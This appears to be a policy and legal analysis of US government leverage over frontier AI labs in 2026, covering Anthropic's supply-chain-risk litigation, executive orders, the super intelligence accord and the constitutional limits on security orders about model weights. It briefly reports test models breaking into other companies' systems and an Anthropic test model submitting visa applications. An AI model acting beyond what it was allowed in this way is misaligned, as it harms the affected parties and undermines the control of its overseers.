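At the meeting on February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act if the company did not give in. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was a danger and the second that it was indispensable. Hegseth did not suggest that Anthropic's models were insecure.

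Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with it, even outside military work. Hegseth made a formal determination under section 4713 on March 3, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). He also designated the company under section 3252. The Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude from its systems, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

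### How the courts ruled

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because each statute has its own route to judicial review. Later that month, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the measures challenged in her court while the case continued. On April 8, a three-judge panel in Washington refused to suspend the section 4713 designation. According to MeriTalk, the panel weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. Anthropic had presented evidence that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts.

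Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on August 27. She found that:

- The government had punished Anthropic for criticizing its views on AI, which violated the First Amendment.
- It should have given Anthropic a chance to respond before damaging its business, and it had shown no urgency that would excuse the failure.
- Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply-chain risk.
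- Hegseth had no statutory authority to forbid contractors all dealings with the company.

The government's evidence was weak. Its whole rationale was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The memorandum relied on the claim that Anthropic could access its models after the military had installed them, but the government later backed away from this, and Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic had no such access. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its only remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that had criticized it in the press. Lin contrasted this professed distrust with the Pentagon's continued contract negotiations right after the designation and the government's ongoing discussions about working with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

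Lin did not say the Pentagon had to buy Claude. Both sides agreed that it could choose any AI supplier it liked.

The Washington court reached the opposite result on September 25, by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. The majority had signaled its view at the May hearing, where Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Katsas's opinion held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorized, as quoted in Huamani (2026), *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

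The two rulings can both be right on the statutes, because section 3252 requires an adversary, while section 4713 covers manipulation by "any person." As 杨 explains, the Washington court did not dispute that Anthropic lacked a bad motive, but held that section 4713 does not require one. The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile, since Lin found illegal retaliation and the Washington majority found that Hegseth had stayed within the Constitution. However, the judges were reviewing different actions, and those before Lin included a government-wide ban and a boycott by contractors.

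Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defended the Pentagon, arguing that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty for commanders. That is a good reason to choose another supplier, but it does not explain why a contractor should have to stop using Claude for its payroll. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the Washington ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

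On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defense work, despite Lin's ruling against the broader ban.

### A designation for weak security

If the Pentagon threatened to designate the illustrative lab because hackers could easily get into its servers, its case would fit the statutes better than the one against Anthropic did. An intruder who can copy a model's weights may also be able to change them, and a foreign intelligence service that tampered with a model used by the military would be the kind of saboteur Congress had in mind. Since the Washington court accepted a reasonable fear about what a supplier itself might do, a documented fear of Chinese or Russian hackers attacking a careless supplier should be easier to defend, even under section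 3252.

Theft alone fits less well, because if a thief copies the weights and changes nothing, the Pentagon's copy works as before. The government could argue that the thief can study the stolen copy to find inputs that make the Pentagon's copy misbehave. That argument is plausible but indirect.

The findings required by statute would also push both sides toward a settlement. The obvious less intrusive measure is for the lab to fix its own security, so an agency that had never asked it to do so would struggle to show that no such measure was available. Section 4713 normally gives the lab 30 days to respond, and the lab could use that time to offer a security plan.

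Whether the lab gives in would depend on its customers. Suppose it sells $200 million of services a year to the Pentagon and $1 billion to defense contractors, who use $400 million worth of those services for Pentagon work. Meeting SL4 costs $300 million, as in the export license example.

| Threat | Annual sales at risk |
|---|---|
| Exclusion from Pentagon systems and contractors' Pentagon work | $600 million |
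| A ban on all business with defense contractors, like the one Lin held unlawful | $1.2 billion |

The lab would probably pay for SL4 under either threat. But if its Pentagon-related sales were only $50 million a year, SL4 would cost as much as six years of those sales, and the lab might well give them up instead. The government would then lose the model and its leverage as a customer, and the commercial weights would be no safer. A designation is therefore useful mainly as a threat, and the threat is hard to believe when the military badly needs the product.

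### Executive Order 14409 and its disclaimer

The administration's main offer of cooperation is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which outlines a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to models. Under the order, agencies are to develop a classified test of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." A developer can ask whether a model it is still building would qualify, and can help choose the partners that receive a covered model early.

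The order declares a policy of protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but it sets no standard for how labs store model weights. Its only specific security requirements, which cover confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk, apply when the government receives access to a model. They protect the lab against careless officials.

The disclaimer of mandatory licensing only prevents officials from reading the section on frontier models as authority for a licensing system. It does not remove agencies' powers under other laws, which another clause expressly preserves. Commerce could therefore still send Anthropic its export order ten days later. According to David Sacks, Anthropic had already refused an informal request. A lab could reasonably conclude that declining a request is legal but may be followed by an order.

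OpenAI agreed to the government's request to offer GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview. This restricted who could use the model, but it did not protect the weights from someone who breaks into the servers where they are stored.

The White House did not publish the framework it finished in August, so outsiders cannot tell whether it includes terms on protecting model weights or how good any such terms are.

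National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, the June memorandum on partnerships with willing companies, comes closest to addressing theft. A partnership could give a lab things it cannot buy, such as intelligence about the groups trying to break in. The main limit is that participation is voluntary, and the lab with the worst security may also be the least interested.

### The September accord

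On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order contained no requests or requirements for the labs. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out that the new term refers to AI in general, not only to systems that exceed human abilities.

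The same day, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behavior, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
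- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

These layers mostly address what a model might do, such as breaking into other companies' systems, as models from several labs had recently done during testing. In Mascellino's account, none of them requires a company to protect its weights from thieves. Amazon and Microsoft, whose data centers store and run other companies' models, have not signed.

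The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told companies to police themselves. Under its text, the measures might one day become laws or regulations. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, interprets this as keeping a tougher system possible. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start," while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility. According to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

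### The task force and its deadlines

To follow up, Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force). Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported in early October that Clayton would lead it. The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). The period ends on February 12, 2027.

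The task force had already warned labs that it would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action." It took its first action because an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). Emil Michael, the defense undersecretary and one of the task force's vice chairs, is now building a system for labs to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and similar problems. Michael had previously negotiated with Anthropic over its military contract and written the memorandum that Lin found thin.

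The reporting system is probably the task force's most relevant project for protecting weights, because a successful theft would be a breach. But labs would report a breach only after the weights were stolen. For earlier warning, they would also need to report failed attempts and weaknesses they find themselves.

On December 3, the White House published the accord's first deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By December 31, 2026, each of the six companies is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. None of the deadlines is for completing an audit.

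An official who cares about theft could still use these dates. The companies have not yet set their minimum standards, and the task force could ask them to include one for storing weights. The new auditors could then check whether the companies meet it. This would need no new law and only a few more lines in a document the companies are already drafting.

The table compares what each arrangement would mean for a lab.

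| Arrangement | Protection of weights | Binding on labs? | If a lab declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | A general policy against theft, but no storage standard | No | No penalty in the order |
| Memorandum 11 | Government help for willing companies | No | The lab goes without the help |
| GPT-5.6 preview | Restricted users, not storage | No public order required it | Untested, because OpenAI agreed |
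| August framework | Unknown | No | Unknown |
| September 29 order | None | No | Nothing to decline |
| September 29 accord | None among the four layers | Only "morally" | No penalty |
| SI Force deadlines | None so far | No | No stated penalty |

### Why a lab agrees

Labs sign agreements even when refusing carries no penalty, partly because they want what the government offers. They also have reason to fear the government's other powers, which may be unrelated to the request. The June export order showed every lab that Commerce could take a product off the market within hours.

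Labs may be especially sensitive to such threats when they need investors. Basu reports that on the day of the accord, Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could exceed $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding. A public dispute with Washington while a lab is raising money could cost it far more than any one government contract is worth.

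A joint agreement also hurts each company's competitive position less than acting alone would. If all six hire auditors, none is at a disadvantage to the others for doing so. A mild agreement may also persuade Congress that a stricter law can wait.

Still, a company may refuse even under heavy pressure. Anthropic gave up a contract worth up to $200 million, and risked much more, to keep two restrictions it considered essential to its purpose. Better protection for model weights is an easier request, because a lab's owners also lose if someone steals the weights. Labs would more likely object to the cost, the loss of foreign staff, or slower research, and a government can negotiate over those more easily than over a company's principles.

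### Is this better than regulation?

The best argument for informal agreements is speed. Six companies agreed to hire auditors within about three months of signing the accord. By comparison, Commerce had more than a year to turn Biden's reporting duty into a permanent regulation and did not finish. Officials can also revise a private understanding in a week when attackers change their methods.

Private talks can also be better informed than a public rulemaking. The National Security Agency can test a model against classified systems and tell the lab what it found, which it could not do in public. A lab can explain its weak points without revealing them to potential thieves. Engineers can say frankly which security measures would work and which would only slow their work.

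Speed matters less for hardening, because building an enclave takes months however soon the parties agree to it. So far, the administration has quickly obtained promises about auditors but not about storage.

Critics see this arrangement as licensing without rules. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* describes developers under the June order as "voluntold," and notes that the agency deciding which models qualify will use a secret benchmark. A normal licensing law would specify what an applicant must do, who decides, how long the decision may take and how to appeal. A lab dealing with the White House may have none of these. Executive Order 14409 states that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

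Suppose an official calls the illustrative lab and asks it to delay a release until it has moved its weights into enclaves. The lab's lawyers find no law that requires this, but they know that Commerce could send an export order the same afternoon, so the lab agrees. There is no written order for a judge to review, and the public may never hear of the request. Officials might not ask the same of a rival that has the same weakness but better political connections.

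Courts can help once the government carries out a threat, as Lin's ruling shows. But her final decision came six months after Trump's announcement, and few smaller companies could wait that long. A lab that gives in before the threat is carried out may have no government action to challenge in court.

Publishing the minimum security standard for all labs, while keeping secret how each lab meets it, would settle some of this disagreement. There are good reasons to keep a lab's network defenses secret, but much less reason to hide the minimum, since RAND and the SL5 Task Force have already published detailed proposals. A published minimum would leave room for private negotiation, and would make it easier to tell whether officials were asking more of a disfavored lab than of its rivals.

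### What labs have accepted

Labs have agreed to more on reporting than in other areas, though mostly about how their models behave. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, and the six signatories of the accord agreed to outside audits. None of the public commitments requires a lab to tell the government where it keeps its weights or how it protects them. The SI Force's reporting system may add warnings about breaches.

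OpenAI limited its preview of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. This restricted access to the model but did not commit OpenAI to keeping the weights secret. Anthropic's shutdown in June does not count as agreement, because Commerce had ordered the company to cut off foreign users.

The accord sets no standard for securing model weights. Memorandum 11 may have led to private arrangements, but no public document names a lab that has accepted a particular security level through it. The accord also does not require staff vetting. Some Anthropic staff must hold clearances for the company to have its facility clearance, but this requirement came from the company's classified work.

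No lab has publicly accepted government supervision. Each company hires its own auditors, who report to a committee of its board. Accepting a government officer who could veto transfers of model weights would be a far larger concession than anything in the accord.

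## Defending an order in court

If bargaining fails and the government issues a formal order, the lab can ask a federal court to block it. A judge would first consider whether the lab can sue and needs immediate relief, then whether a statute authorizes the order and whether officials followed the required procedure. Judges usually leave constitutional questions for last because they prefer not to rule on them when a narrower ground will settle the case. The outcome would therefore probably depend on the wording of a statute, even if the lab's public objections focused on free speech.

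### Who can sue, and how soon

A plaintiff needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the order causes and a court can remedy. A lab that has to rebuild its data centers clearly has such an injury. So does a researcher who loses access to her work, or a customer who loses a service, as Legion LegalTech did in June. The plaintiffs in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court case on President Trump's emergency tariffs, were seven small businesses and twelve states. Even if an official quietly settled with a lab, its staff could still sue.

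A judge can grant a temporary restraining order within days, but it normally lasts no more than two weeks. A preliminary injunction can last until the case ends. To get either one, the plaintiff generally has to show that it is likely to win, that it would otherwise suffer harm no later ruling could repair, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favor pausing the government's action. Military needs can outweigh a serious injury at this stage. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted restrictions on the Navy's sonar training even though the sonar might have injured whales.

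Anthropic's two lawsuits over its supply-chain designations show how much the choice of court matters. Judge Lin in San Francisco granted an injunction 17 days after Anthropic sued. She called the Pentagon's action "contrary to law and arbitrary and capricious," according to Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*. The appeals court in Washington agreed that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm," according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). But the designation stayed in force for the 170 days the court then took to rule. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed three major pro-executive panel rulings since 2018.

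One lab's victory might not help the others, because in 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to limit most injunctions to the plaintiffs. The government can also withdraw an order before a judge rules on it, and then argue that nothing is left to decide. But in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Court let a man continue his lawsuit after the government took him off the No Fly List, because officials had not shown that they would not put him back on it.

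### *Youngstown* and the president's own power

The leading case on orders that cite no statute is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a nationwide strike. A few hours before it was due to begin, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies obeyed under protest and sued, according to the opinions on FindLaw. The government argued that the president had inherent power to prevent a national catastrophe.

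Annenberg Classroom's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* records that the Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found it in neither. Congress had passed laws for taking over plants, but the government had not used them, complaining that the procedure in the Defense Production Act was "much too cumbersome." Congress had also rejected a proposal in 1947 to let the government seize plants in emergency labor disputes.

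Lawyers now rely less on Black's opinion than on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which sorted presidential actions into three categories.

| What Congress has done | The president's power | A possible example for a lab |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized the action, expressly or by implication | At its greatest | A demand under section 705 of the Defense Production Act for a report on how the lab stores its weights |
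| Neither authorized nor forbidden it | Uncertain, in a "zone of twilight" | An order to harden storage that cites only the president's duty to protect the country |
| Expressed or implied its opposition | At its "lowest ebb" | A takeover of the lab, since Congress let the old requisition power expire |

The two sides would dispute whether the hardening order belongs in the second category. The government would say that Congress has never addressed how labs store model weights, and that Jackson accepted that silence from Congress can sometimes invite a president to act. The lab would answer that Congress has passed detailed laws on compulsory orders, exports and secret inventions, each with limits, and that an order ignoring all those limits contradicts what Congress wanted. Jackson used similar reasoning to put the steel seizure in the third category.

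Jackson's reasoning also gives the government an argument. He would have allowed a president the "widest latitude" in commanding the armed forces against the outside world, but not in a lawful economic dispute at home. Theft by a foreign intelligence service is an outside threat, unlike a wage dispute. But the order would apply to an American company that had broken no law, so a court would probably want a statute authorizing it.

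### Reading the statute

Most security orders would cite a statute, and the lab would argue that the government was misreading it. Under *Chevron* deference, named after the 1984 case that established it, courts often had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024).

*Loper Bright* concerned a kind of supervision, a federal agency's requirement that fishing companies carry observers on their boats and pay for them. The Supreme Court told the lower courts to work out the best reading of the statute for themselves. It didn't decide whether the agency had the power to require this.

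The change matters for a lab because many of the government's arguments depend on the meaning of a single word, such as "allocate" in the Defense Production Act or "release" in the export rules. Commerce can explain how it interprets these words, but a judge no longer has to accept its reading just because it is reasonable.

The government keeps some advantages, however. Courts still give weight to an interpretation that officials adopted soon after a law passed and have held ever since. That would help Commerce defend a security survey, since it has surveyed industries under the Defense Production Act for decades, but it would not help defend a new theory of allocation. Judges must also respect discretion that Congress delegated. A judge would decide what "allocate" means in the Act, then leave the president a lot of room to decide when an allocation is necessary.

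### Major questions and the tariff ruling

Under the major questions doctrine, the government needs clear authorization from Congress before it claims a power of vast economic or political significance. For example, the Supreme Court refused to read a law on "safe and healthful working conditions" as permission for a vaccine mandate covering 84 million people. It also refused to read a power to "waive or modify" student loan rules as permission to cancel $430 billion of debt.

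On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that the president cannot impose tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The Act allows him to "regulate" imports, and six justices agreed that this word does not normally include taxing them. They pointed out that Congress mentions tariffs expressly when it wants to permit them.

The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains that the justices split on the major questions doctrine, although news stories often present the ruling as a victory for it.

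| Justices | Could the president impose the tariffs? | Role of the major questions doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | No | It requires clear authorization, even in an emergency |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | No | Unnecessary, because ordinary reading gives the same answer |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Yes | It should not extend to foreign affairs statutes, and Congress was clear anyway |

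The part of Chief Justice Roberts's opinion that applied the doctrine therefore does not bind lower courts. Roberts also based much of that part on Congress's exclusive power to tax, and he left open how the doctrine applies to other powers that touch on foreign affairs. A security order would not impose a tax, and if it rested on export law, the government could reasonably hope to start with the three dissenters' votes. The Defense Production Act is harder to present as a foreign affairs statute, because it mostly directs American companies.

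The lab could still use the reasoning that all six justices shared. It would point out that when Congress wants private companies to guard something dangerous, such as a nuclear plant, it passes a law about security. It could also cite Roberts's observation that no president had used the emergency statute for tariffs in almost fifty years. It could then argue that a new reading of the little-used allocation power to cover network security is just as suspicious.

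The government's best answer is that the order is not big enough to be a major question. Hardening the illustrative lab to SL4 would cost about $300 million, less than a thousandth of the student debt at issue in the loan case. Hardening six such labs would cost $1.8 billion. But courts also consider political significance, and a judge might disregard the cost of the first order if Commerce's theory would let it dictate how every important company runs its computers.

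### Procedure and the record

An order with a sound statutory basis can still fail in court if officials skipped a required procedure, and the required procedures differ from one law to another. Most agency action has to satisfy the Administrative Procedure Act, but Congress exempted most export control decisions. The Defense Production Act has its own, shorter comment procedure for regulations, which officials can waive in urgent circumstances.

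Where ordinary review applies, a judge looks at the evidence and reasons that officials had when they acted. The government's lawyers cannot defend a weak decision with better reasons they think of later. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Lin of the Northern District of California called the government's record "slim." Anthropic (2026) told the Washington court that one formal determination was dated March 3 but reached the company on March 19. Anthropic had already filed its lawsuits by the time it arrived.

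An official who planned to order a lab to harden its security could avoid much of this by first demanding a security report under section 705. The lab's answers would show where its weights were exposed. The official could then write down why those weaknesses mattered, let the lab respond, and explain the deadline. This might take a couple of months, which is a drawback if a theft seems imminent.

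Losing on procedure is less serious for the government than a ruling that the statute doesn't authorize the order, because the government can usually reissue the order with a better record.

### Constitutional claims against each demand

A constitutional claim can defeat an order that Congress clearly authorized. But the claims a lab can bring depend on what the order demands, and some would get the lab money or a hearing without stopping the order.

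| Demand | Main constitutional claim | What the lab or its staff might win |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Unreasonable search | Review by a judge before inspectors enter |
| Hardening | Taking of property through regulation | Compensation, if the burden is extreme |
| Vetting | Lack of fair procedure, or discrimination | Reasons and a chance to respond, or an end to a discriminatory rule |
| Withholding | Prior restraint on speech | Freedom to publish |
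| Supervision | Taking of property through physical access | Compensation |

Any of the five could also be illegal retaliation if officials chose the lab because it had criticized them. Lin found that the Pentagon had done this to Anthropic.

### Are model weights speech?

A free speech claim against a secrecy order matters to labs that want to publish their weights and to researchers who want to publish their methods. A lab that already keeps its weights secret has little reason to make the claim.

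Courts considered a similar problem in the 1990s, when the government required a license to export encryption software. Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish his encryption program, Snuffle. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco decided that programmers use source code to communicate ideas, and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. The opinion is not binding because the court withdrew it to rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules.

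Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs for his course on computers and the law. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed with him that the First Amendment protects source code. But it added that judges should consider what a program does when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it.

Mark and Scher use these cases to distinguish a lab's algorithms from its weights. People write training algorithms in languages such as Python, and other people read, discuss and improve them, but nobody discusses a trillion weights one at a time. They see the weights as instructions to a machine, like object code. They compare a model to a skyscraper, whose appearance may express something even though its elevator shafts and fire exits do not. They also expect courts to protect academic research more strongly than company research.

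This is not settled. A language model's function, unlike a skyscraper's, is to produce language, and Mark and Scher acknowledge that critics may call its functional and expressive parts inseparable. Researchers also publish weights so that colleagues can examine and modify them, which is a way of sharing scientific work even if nobody reads the numbers.

A lab might also cite *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), about state laws that limited how social media companies moderate posts. The Supreme Court said that choosing and arranging other people's posts can be protected expression. A lab makes comparable choices when it trains a model to answer one way rather than another. But Rozenshtein notes that several justices doubted how far this principle extends. The argument also works better against an order to retrain a model than against a ban on releasing weights, which would apply whatever opinions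 the model expressed.

If weights are speech, the outcome depends on the kind of restriction. A rule for every model above a computing threshold is probably content-neutral, so the government would need to show an important interest and a reasonably close fit between the rule and that interest. A rule for models that can explain how to make a biological weapon looks more like a restriction on content, and would have to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. An order forbidding one particular publication faces the hardest test, though the judge in *The Progressive* thought the order against the hydrogen bomb article met it.

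A licensing system falls somewhere between these. Mark and Scher think courts would accept one with clear standards, quick decisions, access to a judge, and the burden on the government to justify a refusal. A private letter from Commerce that imposes a license requirement overnight offers few of those protections.

*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) would help the government defend an order. In that case, the Supreme Court let it forbid Americans to train designated terrorist groups in peaceful dispute resolution, without proof that the training would lead to an imminent attack. Mark and Scher argue that publishing a dangerous model could likewise free up resources for people who want to do harm. This argument is more persuasive for a model that has shown dangerous abilities in tests than for one that might acquire them later.

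### Reports and inspections

The Fourth Amendment bans unreasonable searches, including searches of businesses. It is a weak defense against a written questionnaire because courts generally enforce a demand for information if the agency has authority to ask, the questions are relevant, and the burden is not excessive.

Inspectors usually need the company's consent or a warrant to enter its premises, although a judge can issue a warrant for a routine inspection without evidence of a crime. The main exception to the warrant requirement covers industries with a long history of close regulation. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a warrantless inspection of a junkyard that dismantled cars, because owners could expect inspections under a statute that limited when and how officers could make them.

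The Court has since kept this exception narrow. *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand. The Court listed only four industries that it had treated as closely regulated: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. Hotels did not qualify, so their owners were entitled to have a neutral decision-maker hear their objections before they faced a penalty.

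AI labs have a much shorter history of regulation than hotels, so the illustrative lab could probably turn away inspectors who arrived without a warrant, unless it had agreed to inspections in a contract. Officials with a sensible plan could get a warrant within days, so refusing would protect the lab from a surprise visit more than from the inspection itself.

### Takings

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. The usual remedy is money, so a takings claim tends to make an order more expensive without stopping it.

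Supervision raises the clearest takings claim. California once required farms to let union organizers onto their land for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that this was a taking, even though the organizers came only part of the time. A National Security Agency officer with a permanent desk at the lab would be there much more. The Court said governments can still require reasonable inspections as a condition of a license or permit, but the illustrative lab needs no permit to train a model.

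The government might owe the lab very little for the space one officer's desk takes up. The officer's veto over weight transfers could cost the lab far more, but *Cedar Point* dealt with physical entry and provides no method for valuing a veto.

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data on its pesticides, and the agency could use and disclose some of it in ways that helped competitors. The Court held that the government might owe compensation for data the company had submitted under a promise of confidentiality, but not for data submitted after Congress changed the law to allow disclosure, because Monsanto had chosen to submit that data in return for permission to sell its products.

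A lab that answers a compulsory security survey makes no such bargain. If officials showed the lab's network design to its rivals to raise the industry's standards, the lab would have a good argument for compensation. A successful claim would be much less likely if officials kept the answers confidential.

The lab's weakest claim would be against an order to harden its security. Courts normally treat the cost of obeying a regulation as part of doing business. They look at the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. A $300 million compliance bill is unlikely to support a claim by a company worth hundreds of billions.

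In *Youngstown*, Justice Black noted that earlier cases cast doubt on whether owners could recover compensation for property that officials had taken unlawfully. A lab that thinks an order has no statutory basis should therefore seek an injunction immediately rather than comply and try to collect compensation later.

### Removing staff

A researcher who loses access to the weights may have a stronger due process claim than her employer. The Fifth Amendment guarantees due process, which usually means the government must give notice, reasons and a chance to respond before it takes away something a person is entitled to.

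The closest precedent is *Greene v. McElroy* (1959). William Greene, an engineer and executive at a defense contractor, lost his job after the Navy withdrew his access to classified information based on statements from informants he never met. The Supreme Court ruled for him because neither Congress nor the president had clearly authorized a process that gave him no chance to confront those witnesses. The Court did not decide whether the Constitution would allow such a process if it were clearly authorized.

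The government would rely on *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), about a laborer at a submarine base who was refused a clearance. The Supreme Court said that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that the board hearing his appeal could not review the substance of the Navy's decision. Lower courts have since read the ruling broadly in the government's favor. But *Egan* concerns access to the government's own secrets. Commercial weights belong to the lab, so an official who ordered it to cut off researchers' access to them would have less precedent to rely on.

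A rule based on citizenship would also raise an equal protection claim. In *Hampton v. Mow Sun Wong* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down the Civil Service Commission's ban on hiring most noncitizens because the government defended the ban on foreign policy grounds, and the commission had no responsibility for foreign policy. The Court suggested that Congress or the president might be able to impose the same ban, and President Ford soon did. An order from Commerce about foreign access to technology would be closer to that agency's ordinary work than the hiring ban was to the commission's. But the government would almost certainly lose if officials told the lab to remove US citizens because their parents came from China.

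### Deference and secret evidence

The lab has many possible claims, but judges are reluctant to overrule officials who say that lives or military operations depend on an order. The Washington appeals court ruled for Hegseth partly because it was his job to balance the risks of a new technology, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) is probably the government's best recent precedent on speech. Congress had required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market. The company argued that the law violated its free speech rights and those of the app's roughly 170 million American users. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law within days of hearing the case. It accepted the government's prediction that China might exploit users' data, without requiring proof that China had already done so.

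Courts should accept a prediction that a foreign intelligence service will steal model weights at least as readily as they accepted the government's predictions about TikTok. The main difference is that Congress passed the TikTok law, after hearings and classified briefings, so the case fell squarely into Jackson's first category, in which the president acts with Congress's authorization. A letter signed by one cabinet secretary has much less congressional backing.

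The best evidence of a threat may also be secret. Judges can read classified material in private, and a lab cannot easily rebut a report its lawyers have never seen. But courts have limited this secrecy. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), a Chinese-owned company had to sell its wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The appeals court in Washington held that the company was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence. In the TikTok case, the Supreme Court said it had relied only on the public record.

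Secrecy can hurt the government too. Mark and Scher point out that officials sometimes drop prosecutions over leaks because a trial could reveal more secrets. If an intelligence agency learned of a planned theft by listening to the thieves, the government might abandon the order rather than explain in court how it knew.

### Thirty days at the illustrative lab

Suppose Congress has renewed the Defense Production Act, and Commerce sends the illustrative lab an allocation directive that gives it 30 days to protect every copy of its weights at SL4 and cut off the 240 foreign persons who have access. The lab decides to comply under protest and sue.

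The dates below assume that the trial judge acts as fast as Lin did in March and that an appeals court then sides with the government.

| Day | In court | At the lab |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Commerce issues the directive | Engineers start planning, and lawyers object in writing |
| 4 | The lab sues and asks for an injunction | Managers begin removing copies from the two rented data centers |
| 21 | The judge blocks the directive | The lab pauses the work |
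| 22 | The appeals court suspends the injunction | The original deadline applies again |
| 30 | The case continues | The 240 lose access, and SL4 is still months away |
| 54 | The Supreme Court could rule, if it moved as fast as it did in *Youngstown* | The 240 have been locked out for more than three weeks |
| 192 | The appeals court rules, if it takes as long as it did with Anthropic | The 240 have been locked out for more than five months |

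Even if the courts moved as fast as they did in *Youngstown*, the final ruling would come after the deadline. By then the lab would have fully obeyed only the directive's staff requirements, because revoking access takes minutes and building enclaves takes months. The Act punishes only willful disobedience, so a lab that had honestly tried to meet the hardening deadline would have a good defense. The directive would thus cut off more than a quarter of the people who work with the lab's weights but leave most of its storage unchanged.

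A victory on day 192 would not undo this. Some of the 240 would have taken jobs elsewhere, perhaps at foreign labs, and a judge cannot order them to return. The lab might never get compensation from the government for its lost revenue. The tariff cases show the same problem on a larger scale, since lower courts left the tariffs in force during the appeals and the Supreme Court's opinion did not address refunds.

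The government could also suffer an irreversible loss. If the appeals court left the injunction in place on day 22 and hackers copied the weights on day 40, no later ruling could undo the theft. The judges would have to weigh that risk against the harm to the lab based on a few hurried briefs, and many would give the government the benefit of the doubt.

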